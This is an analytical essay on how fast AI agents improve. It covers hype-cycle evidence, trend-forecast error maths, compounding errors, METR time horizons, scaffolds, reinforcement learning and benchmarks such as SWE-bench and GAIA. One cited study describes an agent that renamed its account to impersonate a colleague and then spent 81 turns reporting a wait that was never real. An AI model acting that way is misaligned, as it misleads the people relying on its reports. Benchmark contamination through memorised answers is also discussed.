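Cutter graded its newsletter's predictions every January. For 1989 it had predicted sales of 7,000 mid-priced tools, 400 mainframe tools and 1,100 tools written in the programming language Lisp. It later estimated actual sales at 4,500, 237 and 970. But of its eleven predictions for the year, which were mostly about direction, such as which kinds of tool would gain ground, it marked eight right and one mostly right. It then announced that the "AI winter", the slump after the boom, was over and that 1991 and 1992 would be even better. Forecasters of agents had much the same trouble with numbers in spring 2023.

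Expert systems that worked dependably did not always stay in use either. Gill traced a sample of commercial systems from a 1987 catalogue and found that by 1992 only about a third were still thriving. Most of the others had faltered because their developers had left, users had never accepted them, or the company's priorities had changed, not because of technical or economic failure. New systems still kept appearing. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* lists 440 in use, and 97% of the publications about them date from 1986 or later. A firm could likewise stop using an agent that works when the person who set it up leaves.

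### Does hype follow a cycle?

The hype cycle, a chart that the consulting firm Gartner has published annually since 1995, is a ready-made forecast of this kind. It shows a new technology climbing to a peak of inflated expectations, dropping into a trough of disillusionment and then rising slowly to productive use. Gartner says the full cycle commonly takes three to five years, though some technologies drop out along the way. If agents entered the cycle with Auto-GPT in April 2023, they should reach productive use between 2026 and 2028 on that timing.

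The evidence for the hype cycle is poor. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the cycle in Gartner's own databases and found that the records did not fit Gartner's reports well. They thought researchers might still usefully look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but within other models of how technologies develop.

*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016, reprinted in Machine Learning Times), by the venture capitalist Michael Mullany, reviews the yearly charts. The 1995 chart included object-oriented programming, which became commonplace, and "emergent computing", which disappeared. It also showed speech recognition as nearly mature, decades too early. Of the more than 200 technologies Mullany found, over 50 appeared for a single year, and only a handful moved through the stages roughly as the model predicts.

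The Economist repeated the exercise in August 2024 with Gartner's data and some of its own. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out. These figures imply that about half of all the technologies fell into the trough and about 30% stayed there. The other half either became common without a marked period of disappointment or never got far enough to have one.

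So a forecaster who saw disappointment with agents in late 2023 had no good reason to expect a recovery on schedule. On these figures, the odds of any recovery were about 40%. A more basic limitation is that the chart's vertical axis measures expectations, and agents could improve steadily while expectations rose and fell.

### How wrong a trend forecast should be

A better reference class for the pace of improvement is other technologies with yearly records of the same quantity. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly been falling. For each past date, they forecast later costs using only the data available by then and measured the errors.

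They use a random walk with drift. Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year, y changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock whose typical size (standard deviation) is K. Shocks are permanent, so if a factory fire raises the cost this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost. Fitting an ordinary trend line means assuming that the cost returns to the line after every disturbance, which makes long forecasts look much safer than they are.

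To forecast y τ years ahead, the forecaster multiplies the average yearly change over the last m years by τ and adds the result to today's y. The forecast can go wrong in two ways.

- New shocks arrive in each of the τ years. Their variances add up to K²τ.
- The average of m noisy changes is an imperfect estimate of the drift, with variance K²/m. The forecaster multiplies that estimate by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ² and gives K²τ²/m.

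The variance of the forecast error is the sum, K²(τ + τ²/m). For short forecasts new shocks cause most of the error. When the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, so that τ equals m, the mistaken drift causes half, and beyond that it dominates. (K is also an estimate in practice, which multiplies the mean squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3) when measured against the estimated K. With five yearly changes that doubles it.)

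Their forecast for solar panels applies the formula. In 2013 a panel cost $0.82 per watt, and the price had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years, with K at 0.15. The expected change in y over the 17 years to 2030 is −1.7, which means a price of about 15 cents. The formula gives a variance of 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or a standard deviation of 0.76. The price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013 only if the error exceeded 2.2 standard deviations, which has a chance of about 1%.

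Farmer and Lafond put that chance at about 5%, because costs in their data did not quite fit the simple formula. Years of unusually fast or slow progress tended to come in runs. When they tested 6,391 forecasts, each made from five yearly changes, the squared errors grew with how far ahead the forecast looked, as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted. Correcting for these runs removed most of the discrepancy. For solar panels, the correction raises the standard deviation to about 1.03 and widens the 95% range for 2030 to between 2 cents and about $1.20.

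Farmer and Lafond's results give some support to extrapolation. Their test errors include the effects of breaks in trends, yet the forecasts were still about as accurate as the corrected formula predicted. Longer histories gave smaller errors, at least up to the 16 years that they tested in most detail, so older data remained useful. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

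In this model, the estimate of drift depends only on the first and last points of the record. If researchers measured agents every month instead of every year, m would be twelve times larger, but τ in months would also be twelve times larger and the monthly variance twelve times smaller, so the forecast error at a given date would be the same. More frequent measurements help average out errors in the tests themselves, but they can't make up for having only three years of history.

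Fast-moving technologies were also less predictable. Milk got cheaper by about 2% a year, with a K of 0.02. Transistors had a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24, and DNA sequencing had a drift of −0.84 and a K of 0.83. The line Farmer and Lafond fitted through all 53 technologies implies a K of about 0.55 for a technology whose cost halves every year. With five years of data on such a technology, the forecast for two years ahead is a quarter of today's cost, with a standard deviation of 0.92 in y. The range within one standard deviation runs from 10% to about 63% of today's cost, and about a third of outcomes should fall outside it. The date when cost will reach a quarter of today's level is uncertain by about 16 months in each direction.

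Those figures are only a rough guide to agents, because Farmer and Lafond studied unit costs, and agents' test scores may change more or less erratically. They also excluded 13 technologies that did not improve significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the middle of a promising run doesn't know whether a technology will end up in that group, so the true errors are probably somewhat larger than the published ones.

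Wright's law, a popular alternative to extrapolating a trend over time, predicts cost from the total number of units produced so far, on the theory that manufacturers learn by doing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods on historical data. Their errors usually had the same sign and about the same size, so production figures rarely helped where the time trend was badly wrong. Experts were not a safe alternative either. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

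### How often trends jump

A random walk with modest shocks makes a sudden leap very unlikely, but some people expect one in AI. Katja Grace and colleagues looked for leaps in 38 technological trends for AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020). They measured each leap in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the leap counts as 95 years.

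*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one leap of more than ten years ahead of trend, and 15 had one of more than a century. In 12 of the 38 (32%), a leap of more than a century also stood out clearly from a well-established trend. The paper counted ten events of this size in all. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead in the speed of sending a message.

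The team had picked trends that looked likely to contain leaps, so 32% is roughly an upper bound for technology in general. Leaps of over ten years appeared in 13 of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size or a building's height, where one determined builder can beat the record by spending more. They appeared in only 2 of 6 trends that tracked how well a product did its main job, and none of those leaps exceeded a century. Tests of agents are closer to this second type of measure.

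The AI cases in the survey showed no large leaps. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years of progress at once between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the deep learning boom, also wasn't a leap of that size compared with the previous two years of results. But this is less reassuring than it looks, because the survey measures a leap by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. For a quantity that doubles every six months, ten years of progress is twenty doublings, or a factor of about a million. An agent that suddenly did tasks sixteen times as long as its predecessor's would be a striking advance, but by this measure it would be only a two-year leap, too small for the survey to record.

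These counts are also hard to turn into a probability, because the result depends on whether the rate is per year or per data point. AI Impacts found 0.001 large, clear leaps per trend per year, which gives a chance of about 0.5% over the next five years. In the same survey, 1.4% of new data points were such leaps, which gives a chance of about 25% if a trend gets twenty new points in five years. The two estimates differ by a factor of fifty because many of the trends include centuries with hardly any recorded data. The rate per data point may be more relevant for a field as busy as AI, but new models arrive so often that each has less time to get ahead of the trend.

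The size of a leap also depends on the curve used to describe earlier progress. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if the growth rate itself had been rising, as on a hyperbolic curve. Some events mattered more for the speed of later progress than for the leap itself. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft beat the airspeed record by 19 years' worth of progress, and the record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year, compared with 16 before. A forecaster who only asks whether agents will leap may miss a change in the rate of progress, which affects a long-range forecast more.

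### Is this the right class?

Whoever picks the reference class usually knows how the cases ended. A commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that people can draw any conclusion they like from history "by cherry-picking the technology". The same objection applies to the four booms. A forecast based only on self-driving cars would have given agents fifteen years, and one based only on image generators would have given them thirteen months. Someone who wanted either answer in April 2023 could have made a respectable argument for it, since agents have to get many steps right in a row, as self-driving cars do, and are software that anyone can download, as image generators are.

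To guard against choosing cases selectively, a forecaster can write down the rule for membership in a reference class first, then include every case that satisfies it, even awkward ones. They can also compute the forecast under several plausible reference classes and treat the disagreement as part of the uncertainty. Neither method makes the answer precise, but a forecaster who used both in 2023 would have ended up with a range of roughly one to fifteen years, and would not have been tempted to predict either "next year" or "not before the 2040s" with confidence.

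The table leaves out failed booms that have been forgotten, so it probably understates the typical wait. All four booms in it ended in something that worked, if Klarna's assistant counts for the chatbots. Amazon opened its Alexa speakers to outside developers in 2015, and they built more than 100,000 voice apps, most of which hardly anyone used. Adding that boom as one that never reached dependable use raises the median of the whole wait from 6.9 years to 7.8, and adding another like it raises the median to 11.4. If The Economist's estimate of six failures for every four recoveries applied here, the median would be "never". Coding agents have already reached dependable use, but that doesn't guarantee that agents that book travel or run a household's finances will.

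The most serious objection is that a boom in tools is a different process from improvement in the technology they depend on. Thousands of developers built Messenger bots in 2016, competing over menus, jokes and connections to shops, but none of that work sped up the arrival of the language models that eventually made such bots useful. Adobe made Generative Fill dependable by training its own model, not by building another Stable Diffusion app. In both cases the second wait in the table mostly measures how long a better model took to arrive. The same may be true of agents, where a volunteer could rewrite the scaffold but not the underlying model. If so, the number of new agent tools was nearly useless for predicting dates, and the long records of Farmer and Lafond are a better precedent than the four booms, provided someone can find a measure that tracks the model's own ability to carry out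 a task.

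## Why the first agents failed and what made later ones better

The agents of April 2023 usually planned a job well and then failed several steps in. Compounding errors explain much of this. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and it never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting n steps in a row right is then p^n, which equals 0.5 when n = ln 0.5 / ln p. The agent finishes a job of that length half the time.

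| Success per step | Steps finished half the time | Chance of finishing 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 4% |
| 95% | 14 | 21% |
| 99% | 69 | 74% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 86% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 97% |

When errors are rare, ln p is close to minus the error rate, so the length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate roughly doubles it. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% per step scores almost the same on a test of single steps, but an agent that uses it can finish jobs twice as long.

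*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used this argument against people who took small gains on short tests as a sign that progress was ending. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made similar assumptions in 2023 on a slide that called such models "doomed" because their errors compound. The formula supports both points, since long jobs are very hard for an agent with a 5% error rate but quickly become feasible as the rate falls. For the length of job an agent can finish to double every seven months, the error rate has to halve every seven months, so each gain in accuracy is half the size of the one before.

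Repairing errors works as well as avoiding them. If an agent notices and undoes half of its mistakes, the length of task it can complete doubles. An agent with a 5% error rate that catches and fixes nine mistakes out of ten does as well as one with a 0.5% error rate. The first agents hardly ever corrected their mistakes. Corin's portfolio agent kept trying to download an article it already had. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. The later model adapted to its mistakes much better, while GPT-4 tended to repeat an action that had just failed.

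### The half-life model

It is often unclear what counts as one step. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take a human expert. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task therefore has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

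The half-life is the 50% time horizon that METR publishes, which is the length of task at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. If Ord's model is right, this number determines the horizon for every other success rate. The 80% horizon is 0.322 (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months, so Ord calculated that once agents reached 50% reliability on tasks of a given length, they would reach 80% about a year later and 99% about four years later. The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter.

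The 80% horizon gives a simple test. Ord used METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's shortform* gives those for GPT-5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, then corrected it to about 12 hours.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon in Ord's model | 80% horizon from METR | Ratio of METR's figures |
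|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

Ord considered the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet within the margin of error. The other two results are harder to explain that way, and Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts about three times. The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* says that Opus 4.6's true 50% horizon is already beyond what METR can measure accurately. But the half-life model would fit only if that horizon were about 3 hours 37 minutes, and METR is unlikely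 to be wrong by that much.

One explanation for the misfit is that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)^κ), a standard model of survival times. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and declines as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found a κ of 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. More capable models failed less often overall, but their κ was not clearly different from that of weaker models. Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), mainly because κ was below 1 for every model.

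The same curve can appear even if the failure rate within each task never declines. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 3 hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, and almost all of the successes at long lengths are on easy tasks. Ord mentioned in a 2025 footnote that such a mixture could produce the curve. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any curve of METR's type can come from a mixture of constant rates if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, as it is for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

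Tasks that take an expert about the same time can differ widely in how hard they are for an agent. According to METR, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, six runs of the same task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

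Zhao then used the agreement between repeated runs to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task, and found no evidence that it declines. The results pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models in METR's older data, and for three of the five that could be tested this way in the newer data. This conclusion holds only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model got all the steps of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same steps began a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573 of 800, mainly because it had to find its numbers in longer lists. METR's data record only whether a run succeeded, so they can't show whether the failure rate rises or falls within a task.

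The misfit therefore probably means that tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for an agent. The misfit matters most to people who need high reliability, because they can't work out the horizon they need from the 50% one. Ord's first model gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while a curve of METR's type through the two horizons in the table gives about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

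### What goes wrong during a run

Researchers have to score each step to see how errors develop. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet when they answered without writing out their reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors after 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69. Larger models lasted considerably longer than small ones, although both could do a single step.

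Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, partly because the text in front of the model kept growing. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect after a clean history, but they did worse the more wrong answers it contained. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, so when the text is full of mistakes, it is likely to add another. This may be one reason the agents of 2023 got stuck in loops, since the scaffold kept adding their failed attempts to the prompt.

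Models that had learned to reason at length before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also do far more steps in a single answer. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six numbers without writing out its reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model made from it, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 reached 2,176, with at least 80% of answers correct. If errors are independent, GPT-5 made about one every 10,000 steps. Adding numbers is much easier than real work, and Sinha and colleagues say doing it well is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks.

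In more realistic failures, agents have overlooked evidence they already had. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. In 95 failed runs by teams of agents, the first fault typically came about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model, Claude, classified these runs. The sample also excludes every run in which an agent fixed a mistake and succeeded, so it can't show how often agents recover.

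*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from an error. Later steps may have been harder, however. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model" that nobody has confirmed. Researchers who score individual steps tend to find that accuracy falls, which is another reason to doubt that agents become more reliable during a run.

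### How much the scaffold matters

An agent's error rate depends on both the underlying model and the scaffold. To separate their effects, researchers keep one fixed and change the other. An early example used SWE-bench, a benchmark built from 2,294 real problem reports in 12 Python projects. For each report, the agent has to change the project's code so that a set of tests passes.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench in several ways. In the simplest, a search program picked out files that looked relevant and the model wrote a fix in one go, which solved 1.31% of the tasks. The same model solved 12.47% with the paper's scaffold, also called SWE-agent. On a subset of 300 tasks, the search method solved 2.67%, a loop with an ordinary Linux command line solved 11%, and SWE-agent solved 18%. The loop therefore added about 8 percentage points, and better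 tools added another 7.

SWE-agent's modest tools showed the model 100 lines of a file at a time, limited the number of search results, and rejected any edit that contained a syntax error. The score on the subset fell from 18% to 10.3% without the special editing command, and to 12.7% when the model was shown whole files instead of 100 lines. The agent scored lower with a search tool modelled on the ones programmers use than with no search tool, because it looked through every result one by one. The ninefold increase in score is less dramatic than it sounds, because the model used for comparison had only one attempt and could not run any code.

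METR (2024) compared the effects of scaffolding and training by testing versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including small programming jobs, server repairs and questions that required web research. In a very simple scaffold, the pretrained model succeeded 5% of the time before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and the version released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. This raised the score only to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. An Auto-GPT release from August 2023 did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model.

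METR had spent only a day or two on instructions for the untrained model, so it may have overstated the effect of training. It also expected that better methods could still improve the agents. But the result fits what testers saw in 2023, when Auto-GPT's elaborate prompts made little difference to how well GPT-4 completed tasks.

Tom Davidson and colleagues had estimated the value of such improvements in 2023. Eli and Joel's *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* explains the team's measure as the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same gain without the improvement. According to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, Davidson's team found that some techniques were worth a factor of 10 to 100, and that LATS, a scaffold that explores alternative sequences of actions, was worth about 10. Outside estimates put the compute used for GPT-4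 at somewhat less than 100 times that used for GPT-3, so the largest of these gains were worth about one generation of models.

Two years later METR compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. METR's scaffolds were ReAct, a plain loop, and Triframe, which proposes several actions and picks the highest-rated one. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports no significant difference. When METR resampled its results many times, Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. Both products are designed for a user who checks in from time to time, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering further help, although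 no user was present.

Other tests show larger effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the medium-difficulty questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 for GPT-5.5. Starace had expected the strongest models to depend less on the scaffold, but they did not reliably do so. However, the simplest scaffold had different web tools from the others, and Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning. The gap for Opus 4.7 was also only 14 points when runs spoiled by a software fault counted as failures.

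Gundlach and colleagues analysed results for 18 models in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models in more than one scaffold and records the cost. At a given price, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. In the best cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. Scaffolds affected some models more than others. On GAIA, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% in one scaffold and 57.6% in another, while GPT-4.1 scored about 50% in both.

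These findings are compatible. Unsuitable tools can greatly reduce an agent's performance, but once its tools are adequate, further work on the scaffold helps much less. The choice of scaffold also matters more when the models being compared are similarly strong, as many on the leaderboard are. Over longer periods, models differ much more. METR puts GPT-4's 50% horizon at about 5 minutes, so Opus 4.6's 12 hours represent about seven doublings. METR's comparison gives no evidence that better scaffolds account for more than a small part of that increase.

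### Training on tasks with a checkable result

Developers first trained chatbots to predict the next token of text and then to imitate good answers, or to give answers that people rated highly. From about 2024 they relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at a task, such as fixing software.

1. The developer gives the agent a fault to repair and a set of tests that a correct repair must pass.
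2. The agent makes several separate attempts, each of which can take dozens of steps.
3. A program runs the tests and gives each attempt a reward, for instance 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the model so that the choices it made in successful attempts become more likely.
5. The developer repeats this with a large number of other tasks.

Reinforcement learning suits the problem of compounding errors because the reward depends on the final result. An attempt in which the agent makes a mistake and corrects it after a failed test gets the same reward as one with no mistakes, so the model can learn to repair errors. A model trained only to imitate finished solutions gets few examples of repair. Reinforcement learning also takes less human work for long tasks, since nobody has to write out a demonstration of every step. But it needs tasks whose results a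 program can check quickly, which is why software and mathematics were obvious places to start.

Reinforcement learning also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If an agent solves a task in 1% of attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing a success to learn from. At 10%, the chance is 81%. Reinforcement learning on long tasks would therefore have taught GPT-4 little in 2023, when the model almost never completed them. The method became more effective as models improved.

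Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 gives some of the best public evidence for the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, largely with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. R1 could carry out over 100 steps in one answer, up from a handful for V3. Some of that gain came from letting the model write out its reasoning, which also helped models without this training. METR found that OpenAI's later training raised GPT-4's score from 5% to 30%, so training after the first stage can make a large difference, though in 2023 it mostly taught the model to follow instructions and please human raters.

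The uneven abilities of later agents also suggest that this kind of training matters. Agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* reports that METR has suggested agents do particularly well on a test called MirrorCode because its tasks have precise specifications, or because AI companies already train on similar ones. It also looks for the same pattern within METR's older tasks and finds that simple, measurable properties of a task don't explain well where agents excel.

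The large laboratories publish little about how they train agents, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning and how much from bigger models, better data and longer reasoning. The model and its scaffold have also become harder to separate. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code, which lets it adapt each to the other.

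### How agents did on four tests

Four well-known tests appeared within about a year of Auto-GPT. WebArena has tasks on working copies of websites, such as a shop and a forum. SWE-bench has software problems, and OSWorld has tasks in ordinary desktop programs. GAIA has questions whose answers are tedious to find, such as how many people enrolled in a certain clinical trial on acne.

| Test | Released | Best score at release | Human score | Later score |
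|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | July 2023 | 14% | 78% | 58% in January 2025 |
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2% | None published | 81% in February 2026, on an easier subset |
| GAIA | November 2023 | 15% | 92% | 65% in 2025 |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 12% | 72% | 75% in March 2026, on a corrected version |

By December 2026 the leading models were several generations newer and had largely solved tests of this difficulty, so the last column understates what agents can do now.

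*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) reported a score of 15% for GPT-4 with plug-ins, but a person had chosen the plug-ins for each question, so the score overstated what agents of the time could do. By early 2025, the agents that *AutoAgent* (2025) compares scored between 47% and 64%. Agents would struggle to reach 100%, partly because the scoring program requires nearly exact wording and can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. People needed only about 6 to 17 minutes per question, so GAIA scores give little evidence of how well agents would do work that takes a day.

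Most of the progress on SWE-bench was on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked were solvable. OpenAI published it in August 2024. According to tdko, the best score was about 64% in April 2025 and 75% that August. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 80.8% in February 2026. Published scores differ partly because of the set-up. Starace cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little tuning and 62.2% with a lot.

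By then the test was saturated, meaning it no longer separated the best agents. GPT-5.2 had scored 80.0%, almost the same as Opus 4.6, although Metavert gives GPT-5.2 a time horizon of 5.9 hours, about half that of Opus 4.6. Scores often level off below 100% because some of the remaining tasks are faulty.

Another problem was contamination, which happens when a model sees the answers to a test during training. The correct fixes for SWE-bench were already on GitHub. In 2024 Yang and colleagues found no link between a problem's age and the agent's success, which was mildly reassuring because older fixes are more likely to be in the training data. But in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory and that many of the tasks models still failed had tests that rejected correct solutions.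 GAIA has a similar weakness, because the answers to its practice questions are public and an agent with web access might find them.

Within about two or three years, agents went from failing nearly every task to completing most of them on four benchmarks that cover different kinds of work. The last ten or twenty points of those gains are hard to interpret, because contamination makes scores too high and faulty tests make them too low. The earlier gains are much too large for either problem to explain.

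### Was strong agency latent in GPT-4?

In April 2023 some people suspected that GPT-4 could already act as a capable agent and lacked only good wrapper code. In *On AutoGPT*, Mowshowitz warned that future models could end up in this position, which he called an "agent overhang". If models kept improving while nobody turned them into agents, whoever finally added the missing code would suddenly have a very powerful agent. He thought it better for people to build weak agents early, so that the dangers would appear gradually.

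Auto-GPT barely improved GPT-4's results on GAIA, though a wrapper should have improved them dramatically if the model had this much unused ability. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) reports that GPT-4 alone scored 4% and Auto-GPT with GPT-4 scored 5%. Auto-GPT was somewhat better on the easiest questions and worse on the medium ones, and neither got any of the hardest right. More careful designs drew out some of the unused ability. FRIDAY, another agent that used GPT-4, scored 24%, and MMAC-Copilot itself scored 26%. Together with the gain from SWE-agent, this shows that the first wrappers wasted much of what the model could do. Even so, MMAC-Copilot failed about three quarters of GAIA's questions, which nearly everyone can answer.

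Thousands of developers worked with GPT-4 for more than a year, many with a strong financial reason to find a much better wrapper, and METR's attempt to find one gained at most 8 points. Still, no experiment can rule out that a wrapper nobody thought of would have done much better.

Training could bring out more hidden ability. DeepSeek made R1 without a new base model, and OpenAI had raised GPT-4's score on METR's tasks from 5% to 30% by training the same base model further. In that sense there was an overhang, but volunteers could not use it without GPT-4's weights. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how good an agent GPT-4 would have become with the training methods of 2025.

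Piltch's forecast that agents would get better if the models did has held up better than Mowshowitz's expectation of several large jumps from improved scaffolds alone. A new scaffold can still raise results quickly when the existing tools are poor, as they were in 2023. But forecasters should give more weight to the models and how developers train them than to scaffolds when estimating the long-run pace of improvement. A better training method can also produce a sudden jump without a new base model, so the dates when laboratories start training larger models only partly predict when agents will improve.

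## Measuring agents by the length of task they can finish

Percentage scores are poorly suited to tracking long trends, because a test like SWE-bench saturates within a few years and much older models would have scored close to zero on it. METR's time horizon covers a far wider range because it measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, which has no maximum. On this scale, OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 reached about 2 seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

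### How METR measures a horizon

The first version, from March 2025, used 170 tasks. METR's staff wrote 66 that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, security and machine-learning problems that take between a minute and 30 hours. The last seven are research engineering problems from a test called RE-Bench, and METR counted each as eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes a 56-minute task in which the agent writes a script to convert data from one format to another and has to infer the rules from sample files. In an eight-hour task, the agent tries to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

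METR gets from these tasks to a horizon in four steps.

1. People do the tasks against the clock. METR's own staff timed the shortest ones. For the rest it hired professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and paid bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.
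2. The agent attempts each task about eight times (six in later measurements). METR counts a run as a success if its score reaches a threshold that represents human performance.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic, which means S-shaped:

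P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

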